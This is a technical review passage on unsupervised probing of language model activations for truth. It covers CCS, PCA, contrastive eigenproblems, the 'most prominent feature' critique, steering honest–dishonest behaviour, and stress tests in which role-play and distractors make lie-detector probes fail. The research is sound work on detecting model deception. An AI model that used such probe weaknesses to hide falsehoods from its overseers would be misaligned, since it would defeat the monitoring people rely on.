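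Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods' answers question by question. If CCS were right 80% of the time and PCA 75%, with independent errors, they would agree on 65% of questions: 60% where both are right and 5% where both are wrong. In every case they examined, the methods agreed more often than independent errors would predict. They take this as support for Emmons's view, because CCS uses the consistency of truth and PCA was not designed to. But this is weak evidence, because some questions are harder than others, and two quite different probes would tend to fail on the same ones. The result shows that the methods have something in common, but not that they find the same direction.

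### When the largest difference isn't truth

PCA depends on truth being the largest difference within the pairs. Suppose the differences had only two entries. The first is $+2a$ when "Yes" is correct and $-2a$ when "No" is. The second is $+2b$ or $-2b$ depending on some nuisance feature that has nothing to do with the answer. The variances are $4a^2$ and $4b^2$, so the top component is the truth axis if $a > b$ and the nuisance axis if $b > a$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, the top component is (0, 1):

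| Correct answer | Nuisance feature | Difference | Reading | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | present | (2, 3) | 3 | A |
| Yes | absent | (2, −3) | −3 | B |
| No | present | (−2, 3) | 3 | A |
| No | absent | (−2, −3) | −3 | B |

Each class contains "Yes" and "No" equally often, so accuracy is 50%. With $b = 0.9$ it would be 100%. The change is abrupt even though the first entry shows the correct answer perfectly in both cases.

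The failure is harder to notice if the nuisance feature is correlated with truth. Suppose the two agree on 80% of pairs. The top component is then about (0.46, 0.89), which includes some of the truth axis, but the nuisance feature still determines the sign of every reading. The probe therefore scores 80% and looks like a decent truth detector.

The other methods have the same problem. Both axes satisfy CCS perfectly and have a two-peaked loss of zero if the two texts in each pair have equal and opposite readings on each axis.

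An unrelated feature can affect the difference between the two texts of a pair even though both texts share it, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose half the questions mention a horse, and the model computes a feature that is 1 when exactly one of two things is true: the text mentions a horse, or the answer is "Yes". In pairs with a horse, this feature is 0 on the "Yes" text and 1 on the "No" text. In the other pairs it is 1 and 0. The difference, "Yes" minus "No", is therefore −1 with a horse and +1 without. These differences average to zero, so subtracting the means does not change them, and a search could sort the questions by whether they mention a horse. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models do represent such combinations.

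The balance of correct answers matters for a similar reason. If "Yes" is correct for a share $p$ of the pairs, subtracting the means leaves a variance of $16a^2p(1-p)$ along the truth axis. With $a = 1$, this is 4 when $p$ is one half but 1.44 when $p$ is 0.9. A nuisance feature with $b = 0.7$ has a variance of 1.96, which would exceed the variance along the truth axis on the unbalanced set but not on the balanced one.

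A 2023 forum post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, reports that label imbalance harms CCS and other methods based on contrast pairs. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using solutions to school mathematics problems. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than on a balanced set, as the calculation predicts. When all were incorrect, both did as well or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. So truth in these activations is not just one vector added or subtracted. The two methods still responded alike in both cases, as one would expect if the pairs matter more than the loss.

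### How much consistency is hidden in the variance

Emmons's argument may suggest that PCA ignores logical consistency, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it does so entirely. The algebra is less clear-cut. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the readings of a pair's two centred activations along some direction. The variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\, 2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

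Laurito and colleagues note that the first part is large when readings are far from zero, like the confidence that CCS rewards, and that the second is positive when the two texts' readings have opposite signs. Readings of 2 and −2 contribute 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, while readings of 2 and 2 contribute 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. Taking the difference therefore favours directions whose readings change sign within a pair. PCA's good performance shows that the particular loss in CCS is replaceable, but not that consistency is irrelevant.

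The midpoint-displacement loss of Fry and colleagues, described above, shows more exactly how PCA and CCS are related. Its weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises pairs whose readings fail to cancel. When $\lambda$ is 0, only the variance of the differences remains, so the top principal component minimises the loss. When $\lambda$ is 0.9 or above, the loss gives directions much like those of CCS. The two methods are therefore close to opposite ends of one scale. Fry and colleagues got their large gain on BoolQ by setting $\lambda$ to 0.

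### PCA beyond yes-or-no questions

PCA on contrasting texts became a general tool in 2023. Zou and colleagues used it in representation engineering, a method for reading and changing concepts such as honesty through directions in a model's activations. They compared the activations on prompts that differed in the concept, and extracted a direction from the differences by PCA or by averaging.

If people know which prompt in each pair is honest and compute every difference as honest minus dishonest, the concept lies in the average difference, and centring the differences before PCA removes it. For example, the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1) have the average (4, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA returns the second axis and misses the concept. Varying the order of subtraction between pairs avoids this, since the concept then adds to the variance instead of the average.

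In the same year, Marks and Tegmark applied PCA to plain true and false statements on narrow topics, such as which country a city is in, and found that the true statements separated clearly from the false ones. They didn't need differences within pairs, because the statements in each data set were already alike in most ways other than truth. Schouten and Bloem report that Marks and Tegmark also warned that truth can be correlated with other features, in which case the direction that best classifies statements may not be the one along which truth changes.

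### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem accept that CCS owes much of its success to variance, but regard this as a flaw to correct. On the film reviews, CCS probes trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no component along the leading principal components of the activations, while probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component. The confidence loss thus pushes CCS towards high-variance directions, even where truth lies along a direction with lower variance.

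Their alternative, relative consistency, compares how well the two readings cancel with how large they are. Three invented directions illustrate the difference. On the first, the readings are 1 and −1 with a little noise. On the second and third, the two texts' readings are unrelated, and they vary a lot on one direction and hardly at all on the other.

| Direction | Mean squared sum | Mean squared difference | Total, $E[X^2]+E[Y^2]$ | Sum minus total | Sum divided by total |
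|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 | −2 | 0.05 |
| Noisy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

A search for the smallest sum picks the quiet direction, and PCA picks the noisy direction, which has the largest difference. Comparing the sum with the total, using either of the last two columns, picks the truth direction.

Both comparisons have exact solutions. Let the rows of the matrix $A$ be the centred activations of the "Yes" texts, and those of $B$ the activations of the "No" texts. The sums are the rows of $C = A + B$. The subtraction version solves

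$$\left(C^\top C - A^\top A - B^\top B\right) w = \left(A^\top B + B^\top A\right) w = \lambda w$$

and takes the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. Written out for one direction, the expression is $w^\top(A^\top B + B^\top A)\,w = 2\sum_i (w \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^+))(w \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^-))$. The method thus finds the direction along which the products of the two readings are most negative overall. Compared with PCA on the differences, it keeps the consistency part of the variance and drops the confidence part. In terms of the Fry loss, this corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, midway between the two ends. The division version solves

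$$C^\top C\, w = \lambda \left(A^\top A + B^\top B\right) w$$

and takes the smallest eigenvalue. Here $\lambda$ is 0 when the readings are exact opposites, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are identical. Unlike CCS, neither version needs a random starting point.

Schouten and Bloem tested these methods on Llama-2-7b. At the answer word, PCA was within about a point of CCS on the five data sets where CCS works reliably, much as Emmons's argument predicts. At the full stop immediately after it, the picture changed:

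| Data set | CCS median (range over 30 starts) | Top principal component | Subtraction version | Division version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92% (92–92) | 56% | 93% | 94% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% (99–99) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Cities and countries | 98% (98–99) | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% (92–93) | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88% (87–89) | 87% | 89% | 88% |
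| EntailmentBank | 93% (48–94) | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 85% (81–93) | 81% | 87% | 87% |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 47% (47–52) | 49% | 48% | 47% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 57% (45–68) | 58% | 58% | 56% |

On three data sets, the first principal component did little better than guessing, while CCS was more than 90% accurate. The truth direction was a later component. The second component reached 97% accuracy on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth reached 94% on number comparisons. These results are real cases of the two-axis example and the best evidence against the strong form of Emmons's view. Every method used the same pairs, so the difference must come from the methods' objectives. The CCS loss seems to add little where the answer word itself makes truth the largest difference, and much more one token later.

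The eigenproblem methods matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS gave stable results. Where CCS was unstable, they mostly fell between its worst and best runs, so their main advantage there is that they need only one computation and don't depend on a random starting point.

Contrast pairs and variance have a limitation that matters for steering. Suppose that making a statement true moves its activation along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature moves it along (1, 1). Reading along (1, 0) would mix the two features. Reading along (1, −1) ignores the second feature and measures only truth, but adding (1, −1) to an activation would change more than its truth. The best directions for reading and writing therefore differ. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find each separately, by starting from the sums for one and the differences for the other. They could not, because both approaches give the same eigenvectors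 in opposite order.

### How many directions are consistent

CCS returns a single direction, while solving an eigenproblem returns a full set, ranked by eigenvalue. If the pairs isolate one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was on Amazon reviews. On SNLI the eigenvalues declined gradually, and in general they were more spread out on the data sets where CCS was unreliable. Some of CCS's failures may therefore occur because the pairs differ in several ways at once.

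This can be used on COPA, the set of cause-and-effect questions, where every method was close to chance. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects. Two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the questions with the most extreme scores on the direction for the first and found that it tracked sentiment. For "The host served dinner to his guests", it gave 3.2 to "His guests went hungry" and −2.3 to "His guests were gracious". Scores were near zero when neither answer was particularly good or bad. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best CCS run.

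The eigenvalues showed two candidate directions without using any labels, but a person had to recognise sentiment in one, and an answer key was needed to show that the second tracked the correct answers. Even a single dominant eigenvalue would not prove that a search had found truth. If the answers in a data set differed mainly in sentiment, the dominant eigenvalue would correspond to sentiment.

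Sometimes a researcher wants several directions. Bürger and colleagues (2024) had found that models represent truth together with polarity, meaning whether a statement contains a negation, in a shared subspace. Schouten and Bloem replicated this with four versions of each statement about a city:

| Statement | True? | True without "not"? | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | affirmative |
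| Paris is not in France | no | yes | negated |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | affirmative |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | negated |

They looked for directions along which the four activations cancel when added. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether the version without "not" was true, and the third separated affirmative from negated statements. Finding three directions was expected, since four versions can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, but the result is informative because each direction matched a distinction people can name. It also shows a danger in using only affirmative statements, for which the first two distinctions are identical. A search could then return either direction or a mixture, and a probe that relied on the second would be wrong on every negated statement.

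### Training a steering change from pairs

Contrast pairs can also be used for steering without choosing the direction by variance. *AntiPaSTO* starts from 800 of the honest–dishonest prompt pairs described earlier and reads the activations at the last token of each prompt. It estimates that the two activations in a pair have about 95% in common. Averaging the remaining differences, or taking their top principal component, would give an ordinary steering vector. *AntiPaSTO* argues that such a vector separates the two kinds of prompt but may not control what the model does.

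The method trains a reversible change to some of the model's weights instead of adding a vector. It factors each chosen weight matrix into input directions, output directions and strengths, then learns a rotation of the input directions and an adjustment to the strengths. A coefficient of +1 or −1 sets the direction of the change. The training loss is lower when the two settings shift the honest–dishonest difference in opposite directions along its original axis. One constraint keeps the next-token probabilities close to the original model's, and another requires the two settings to move the model's preferences in opposite directions. As with PCA, the training doesn't determine which setting means "honest", so a small validation set is used afterwards to identify it.

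*AntiPaSTO* tested the result on Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, using 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas not used in training. Steering reversed the model's answer on 29.9% of the questions about honesty, with 1.9% in the wrong direction. Asking the model to be honest or dishonest reversed 10.0%, with 1.3% in the wrong direction, while adding an ordinary steering vector reversed none. The pairs thus contained a usable signal that simple arithmetic did not extract, although training a change to many weight matrices is a much stronger intervention than adding one vector. The method was less reliable on larger models, and Llama-3.1-8B remained difficult to steer even after a search over training settings.

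Steering also reversed 47.0% of the answers to control questions unrelated to honesty, such as arithmetic and favourite colours, while prompting reversed 13.4%. So even though the prompts in each pair differed by a single word, the change trained on them affected much more than honesty.

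## The view that these searches return whatever is most prominent

After CCS subtracts each side's mean, it relies on truth being the most obvious difference left within a pair. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research argued that nothing in the method ensures this, though they had at first been fairly optimistic about CCS. They concluded that CCS, PCA and similar searches return whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which could be truth, a random word or somebody else's opinion. They supported this with two theorems about the CCS loss and with experiments that add a competing feature to the prompts.

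Farquhar and colleagues use "prominent" for the feature favoured by "inductive biases", meaning everything besides the loss that affects where training ends up, such as the prompt, the model and the optimiser. That definition makes it almost a tautology that a search returns the most prominent feature. Laurito and colleagues give a measurable definition, in which a salient feature is a direction with high variance. PCA returns such a direction by construction, so the claim can really only be tested on CCS.

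### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The first theorem says that the following probe has the lowest possible CCS loss:

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The proof consists of putting these values into the loss:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = (h - h)^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

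The confidence loss is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe does better. The averaged answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[h + 1 - (1 - h)\right] = h$, so the probe sorts the questions by $h$, whatever $h$ is. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters:

| Question | Correct answer | $h$ (even number of letters) | $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ | Loss |
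|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Madrid in France? | No | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is ice cold? | Yes | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is Rome in Spain? | No | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

This probe is right half the time and has a perfect score on the loss. All 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to four questions do equally well, because the loss only compares the two texts within each pair. Reversing the answer to any one question therefore doesn't affect the rest.

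Real probes can't reach zero loss, because the sigmoid function only outputs values strictly between 0 and 1. The second theorem covers them, after a small correction. The original confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. If a probe had to give the same output $k$ to every text, its loss would be $(2k-1)^2 + k^2$, which is lowest at $k = 0.4$, although nobody has a reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the symmetric version that Schouten and Bloem later adopted:

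$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-),\; 1-p(x_i^+),\; 1-p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

Now take any probe $p$ that classifies the questions as $f_p$, and any other classification $g$. Where $f_p$ and $g$ agree on a question, leave the probe's two outputs alone. Where they disagree, replace each output by one minus itself. In symbols,

$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \left[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\right], \qquad a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a$$

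The sign $\oplus$ stands for "exclusive or", which for zeros and ones is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The new probe classifies the questions the way $g$ does and has the same loss as the old one. The consistency loss squares $p(x_i^+) + p(x_i^-) - 1$, and reversing a pair, which replaces each output $p$ with $1 - p$, only changes the sign of that number. The symmetric confidence loss uses the smallest of four numbers, and reversing a pair only reorders them. For example, the outputs (0.9, 0.2) become (0.1, 0.8). Both pairs have a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.01, but the averaged answer moves from 0.85 to 0.15. Under the original confidence loss, the second pair would have had a lower loss than the first.

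### What the theorems leave open

Farquhar and colleagues say they proved only that such probes exist, not that the probes can be linear or that training would find them. CCS looks for one direction in the activations, and there may be no direction that tracks the number of letters in a question. The theorems cover all possible functions of the questions, so they don't directly contradict the argument by Burns and colleagues that few other features in a model behave like truth.

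Requiring the probe to be linear does little to restrict the search when there are fewer training texts than dimensions, because a linear probe can then usually fit almost any balanced labelling of the training questions. A probe fitted to an arbitrary labelling would normally fail on new questions, so the transfer results of Burns and colleagues are evidence that CCS finds something less arbitrary.

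The theorems do show that a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth. If CCS works, it must be because of the model, the prompts and the optimiser, and nobody has a general argument that these favour truth. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues on "disentangled" representations, which apparently cannot be identified without supervision either. They also cite earlier warnings about CCS from Roger, who built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy, and from Levinstein and Herrmann, who found CCS probes uncorrelated with truth.

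### Random words

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared a default prompt with a modified one. They used T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla-70B, an autoregressive model whose activations they read at layer 30 of 80. They compared CCS and PCA with k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. They used a probe with random weights as the lower baseline and a probe trained on labels as the upper baseline. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

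In the simplest experiment, each film review appears in a pair of prompts, one stating that its sentiment is "positive" and the other that it is "negative". The modified version adds "Banana" to the end of both prompts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both prompts in the rest. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods (PCA, k-means and CCS) classified sentiment well with the default prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with the modified ones. PCA and k-means separated the modified prompts by the added word instead. The CCS probes split into two groups, and a substantial number of them identified the word with 100% accuracy.

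It matters that the word comes last, because the probes read the activation of the last token, where the model had just processed "Banana" or "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that few real data sets would contain such a strong distraction.

Results for other combinations of model and data were less uniform. T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla on reviews and on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, with lower accuracy. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words, though some CCS probes still found them. Chinchilla on DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, is the most useful case. The correct choice lay along the top principal component and the added word along the second. PCA and k-means found the correct choice, but CCS sometimes found the added word. CCS therefore does not always return the direction with the most variance, so "most prominent" describes its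 behaviour only loosely.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on film reviews with six newer models and different random words. On Mistral-7B, CCS reached 53% accuracy on sentiment and PCA 51%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%, so sentiment was still easy to read from the activations, but CCS and PCA did not find it.

### Why a shared word doesn't cancel

These results are puzzling because both texts in a pair end in "Banana", so the word should cancel out when one activation is subtracted from the other. A plain "Banana" detector would also have a high CCS loss, because it would output 1 for both texts.

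The horse example above points to the solution: the activations can contain a component that depends on the word and the answer together. Let $w$ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Let $a$ be +1 for the text that says "positive" and −1 for the text that says "negative". Their product behaves differently from either one:

| End of the text | Word $w$ | Answer $a$ | Product $aw$ |
|---|---|---|---|
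| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product is −1 when exactly one of "Banana" and "positive" is present, so it is an exclusive-or feature. Let $t$ be +1 if the review really is positive and −1 if it is negative. The product $at$ is then +1 for a correct text and −1 for an incorrect one. Suppose that the model stores all of these along separate directions:

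$$\phi = w\,u_{\text{word}} + a\,u_{\text{answer}} + at\,u_{\text{truth}} + aw\,u_{\text{product}}$$

If the words and the reviews are balanced, $w$ and $t$ average zero. The mean of the "positive" texts is then $u_{\text{answer}}$, and the mean of the "negative" texts is $-u_{\text{answer}}$. Subtracting the means leaves

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = w\,u_{\text{word}} + t\,u_{\text{truth}} + w\,u_{\text{product}}, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = w\,u_{\text{word}} - t\,u_{\text{truth}} - w\,u_{\text{product}}$$

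and the difference between them is

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-) = 2t\,u_{\text{truth}} + 2w\,u_{\text{product}}$$

The plain word component cancels, and subtracting the mean removes the plain answer component. The product component remains, and its sign shows which word the pair contains. The two texts have opposite values along $u_{\text{product}}$, as CCS requires. A probe along this direction is the one in the first theorem, with the added word as $h$. As in the earlier example with two axes, PCA picks whichever of $u_{\text{product}}$ and $u_{\text{truth}}$ is longer.

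More subtraction doesn't obviously help, because truth has the same form. Whether a text is correct depends on its answer and on a property of the question, just as $aw$ does. A step that removed every such product would remove truth as well. (Laurito and colleagues have proposed a more selective repair.)

This explanation requires models to store exclusive-or features along their own directions. In an online discussion of the paper, its authors suggested that models might do this because, with separate directions for two yes-or-no features and for their exclusive or, later layers can compute any logical combination of the two features with a weighted sum. They added that the exclusive-or direction might be especially useful after a "Yes" or "No", whose truth depends on the statement before it.

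Samuel Marks thought this implausible and set out to refute it, but Laurito and colleagues cite his tests as evidence for it. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of which contained "not". A linear probe could detect almost perfectly from Llama-2-13B's activations whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, though the model has no obvious use for this information. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe reached at most 75% accuracy, which is possible using only the two simple features. So the exclusive-or directions seem to come from training, not just from having many dimensions. They varied less than the simple features did, but this does little to stop CCS from finding them, because its subtraction step has already removed the simple features.

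### An opinion that the prompt states

The next experiment uses a more realistic distraction, another person's opinion. The prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies. After each review, it says that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random, and then continues with "I think it is" and one of the two labels. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. This happened at every layer Farquhar and colleagues tried. T5-FLAN-XXL required a stronger distraction, so they used prompts that stated Alice's opinion five times.

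Farquhar and colleagues caution in a footnote that the feature the probes find might only record whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text are the same word, rather than what Alice believes. The algebra above shows why a detector of matching words would sort the reviews by Alice's opinion without representing anyone's beliefs. If $w$ now stands for Alice's word, $aw$ is +1 when the label repeats it and −1 when it doesn't.

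The prompt also makes it unclear what counts as a correct answer. If everyone always copies Alice, a speaker who says "I think it is positive" is probably copying Alice too. A model that predicts the label from this context should give Alice's answer, regardless of the review.

On Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect. Accuracy on the real sentiment was 56% for CCS and 68% for PCA, compared with 85% for a labelled probe, but only a few CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion instead. Her opinion often interfered on several other models too, though less than in the original experiment. A competing feature can thus prevent a search from finding truth even when the search does not return that feature.

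### An opinion that the prompt only implies

Farquhar and colleagues then removed the cue from the individual questions. They used the DBpedia task, which offers two possible topics for each text. Each prompt includes three worked examples of Alice choosing a topic. In the modified version, Alice answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company, and the prompt explains that she dislikes capitalism. The final question ends with "Alice says" and one of the two choices, so her answer has to be inferred from her rule.

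Half of the test questions were about companies, and Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign of each probe using only the other half. A probe that followed Alice would then be right on most topics and wrong on companies, which distinguishes it from a probe that is generally inaccurate. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes showed this pattern. The rest mostly gave the correct topic, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means remained accurate on companies, but a plot of the leading components showed four clusters, one for each combination of correct choice and company or non-company.

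The wording is also a problem here, because each text in a pair asserts that *Alice says* "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". Given her rule, the true text about a company is the one in which she gives the wrong topic. One could therefore argue that the probes that followed Alice were the ones that tracked truth.

The result did not hold for the other models. CCS stayed accurate throughout on T5-FLAN-XXL. On T5-11B, even with the default prompt, it scored much better on companies than on other topics, where its accuracy was about 60%. Farquhar and colleagues think these probes had mostly learned to recognise texts about companies. If so, the probes found a competing feature that nobody had planted.

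Laurito and colleagues tried three smaller models and found no probe that followed Alice. They suggest that Chinchilla's size explains the difference. Their own data limit what size could explain, because the smaller models' outputs did follow her:

| Model | Accuracy of the model's own answers on companies, default prompt | With Alice's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% |
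| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

So these models picked up Alice's rule well enough to act on it, but on Mistral-7B the top principal component still gave the correct topic on every company question. The rule was presumably represented somewhere, but not prominently in the activations that were probed. This is also the kind of case that Burns and colleagues designed CCS for.

### Three ways to ask the same question

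The last experiment compares three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without adding a competing feature. The default prompt gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true. The "literal" prompt first asks for literal interpretation and careful research that avoids common myths. The "professor" prompt includes the same instructions but says they were given to a Professor Smith.

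On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The improvement did not depend on the professor, since the literal prompt, which has none, also helped. Differences between prompts were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and most results on T5-11B were close to chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such instructions, and that there is no principled way to decide which prompt is right.

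An alternative explanation is that the instructions change what the model does. A model may assess the literal truth of an answer only if the prompt calls for it, in which case a good truth detector should fail on the default prompt. Laurito and colleagues provide a way to check. They considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and got results on them that were too variable to interpret, so they switched to a set of true and false claims called CommonClaim. On Mistral-7B the accuracies were:

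| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Labelled probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The labelled probe did equally well with every prompt, so the model still represented which claims were true when given the default prompt. That prompt made the information harder to find without labels. This supports the prominence view better than the original experiment did.

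### Competing features in newer tests

The tests with "banana" and an imaginary Alice are artificial, and the models above date from 2024 or earlier. Canavan and colleagues tested more natural distracting features on Llama 3.1 8B. They paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each school mathematics problem, then altered one of the two at random. Adding a statement that a character agreed with the altered solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and a change of tense by less than 2.

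They also used political statements with two independent labels, factual correctness and political leaning. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's answers matched that label better. With a prompt about factual correctness, all methods except combinations of many PCA probes still matched political leaning better. On comments from a news site, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even with a prompt about sexual explicitness.

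The methods that failed included few-shot prompting and a probe trained with labels on the easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers. The problem can therefore arise with methods other than CCS and PCA, whenever nobody has correct labels for the task itself. However, Canavan and colleagues infer which features are most salient largely from which ones the methods return, so their explanation remains untested until someone measures salience separately.

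These searches can also miss a prominent feature. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. When Llama 70B was prompted only to judge which poem was better, the paper's method did no better than guessing, as intended. The word "sun" is trivial to detect, but nothing about the task made it the relevant feature.

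### Simulated characters

Farquhar and colleagues expect the difficulty to outlast CCS. A future method that checked more logical rules would probably ignore "Banana". But representing what political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe helps a model predict internet text, and these beliefs are consistent in the same ways that knowledge is. Somebody who thinks the earth is flat will also deny that it is round, and will draw the usual conclusions from "and" and "or". A search that relies on consistency therefore can't distinguish a character's beliefs from the model's own. The reporter that predicts human belief, from the diamond example, would pass the same tests.

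Burns had suggested that only a few such features would exist, so researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because models can represent a great many features. They present their argument as a hypothesis, and the Alice experiments support it only weakly, because matching words could also explain the results. The argument also depends on a character's beliefs becoming prominent enough for a search to return them.

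*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) is relevant to that premise. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past and applied truth probes trained with labels. When a prompt described the character, the model stated the character's identity correctly in every test, but the probe scores still mostly followed modern standards of truth. The scores were scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores of false claims that the character would have believed by only 0.05, and more intensive character training raised them by 0.12.

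The characters' beliefs did affect the scores. Sturgeon and colleagues compared false claims that each character would have accepted with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Role-play consistently lowered the scores of the accepted claims less than those of the rejected claims. An unsupervised search could in principle pick up this signal, but it was much weaker than the signal for truth.

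In these tests, the user's message contained the claims. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested eight existing linear probes and a new one on answers that the models wrote themselves, some as a normal assistant and some in roles such as flat-earther or medieval physician. The score again measures how well a probe ranks true answers above false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The table gives the scores of four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

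| What the probe was trained on | True answers as assistant, false ones in role | Both kinds of answer after the role's prompt | Role privately holds a false belief | False answer obeys a formatting instruction, true one doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and untruthful instructions, using PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Labelled true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
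| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second column of scores is the fairer test, because in the first a probe can succeed just by detecting the role's prompt. The PCA probe is the closest to an unsupervised search, although people wrote the instructions that define its pairs. It ranked nearly every answer by whether the answer followed instructions, and the role's private belief didn't mislead it at all. This fits the general claim that a search returns something prominent that happens to accompany truth, but it fits the specific prediction about simulated beliefs less well.

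The new probe shows that a direction for what the assistant would normally call true can remain readable during role-play. von Klinski and colleagues found it using labelled training data, a third of which consisted of questions where the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly. The true statement always disobeys the prompt in those questions but follows it in the rest. With labels, training can select the direction that classifies statements correctly in both parts. A search without labels could use the same texts, but truth and obedience would each give a consistent direction, and the search would tend to return the one along which the pairs differ more.

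## The view that directions should be found by their effect on later layers

The searches described so far look at how activations differ between texts. But how much activations vary along a direction can be a poor guide to how strongly changing it would affect later layers. In April 2024, Andrew Mack proposed searching for directions by their effect on later layers instead. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced the unsupervised steering vectors described earlier, which an optimiser adjusts at an early "source" layer to change a later "target" layer as much as possible.

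Mack hypothesises that a transformer's early layers work out basic meanings, its middle layers turn these into a plan, and its last layers turn the plan into words. Pushing an early layer's activations in some direction might then switch the model to a different plan, and a large change in a later layer would be a sign of this. The push should also have a similar effect on other prompts, because a strange answer to a single prompt could be a fluke. Mack also suggests using the method to scan quickly for what can be steered in a model, before anyone spends time on labelled examples of a particular behaviour.

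### The objective

The search adds one vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at the source layer, at every token. $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the resulting activation at the target layer for token $t$ of prompt $i$, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the activation without steering. The optimiser solves

$$\max_{\theta:\ \|\theta\| = R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{t \in I_i}\left\|Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0)\right\|^{p}\right)^{1/q}$$

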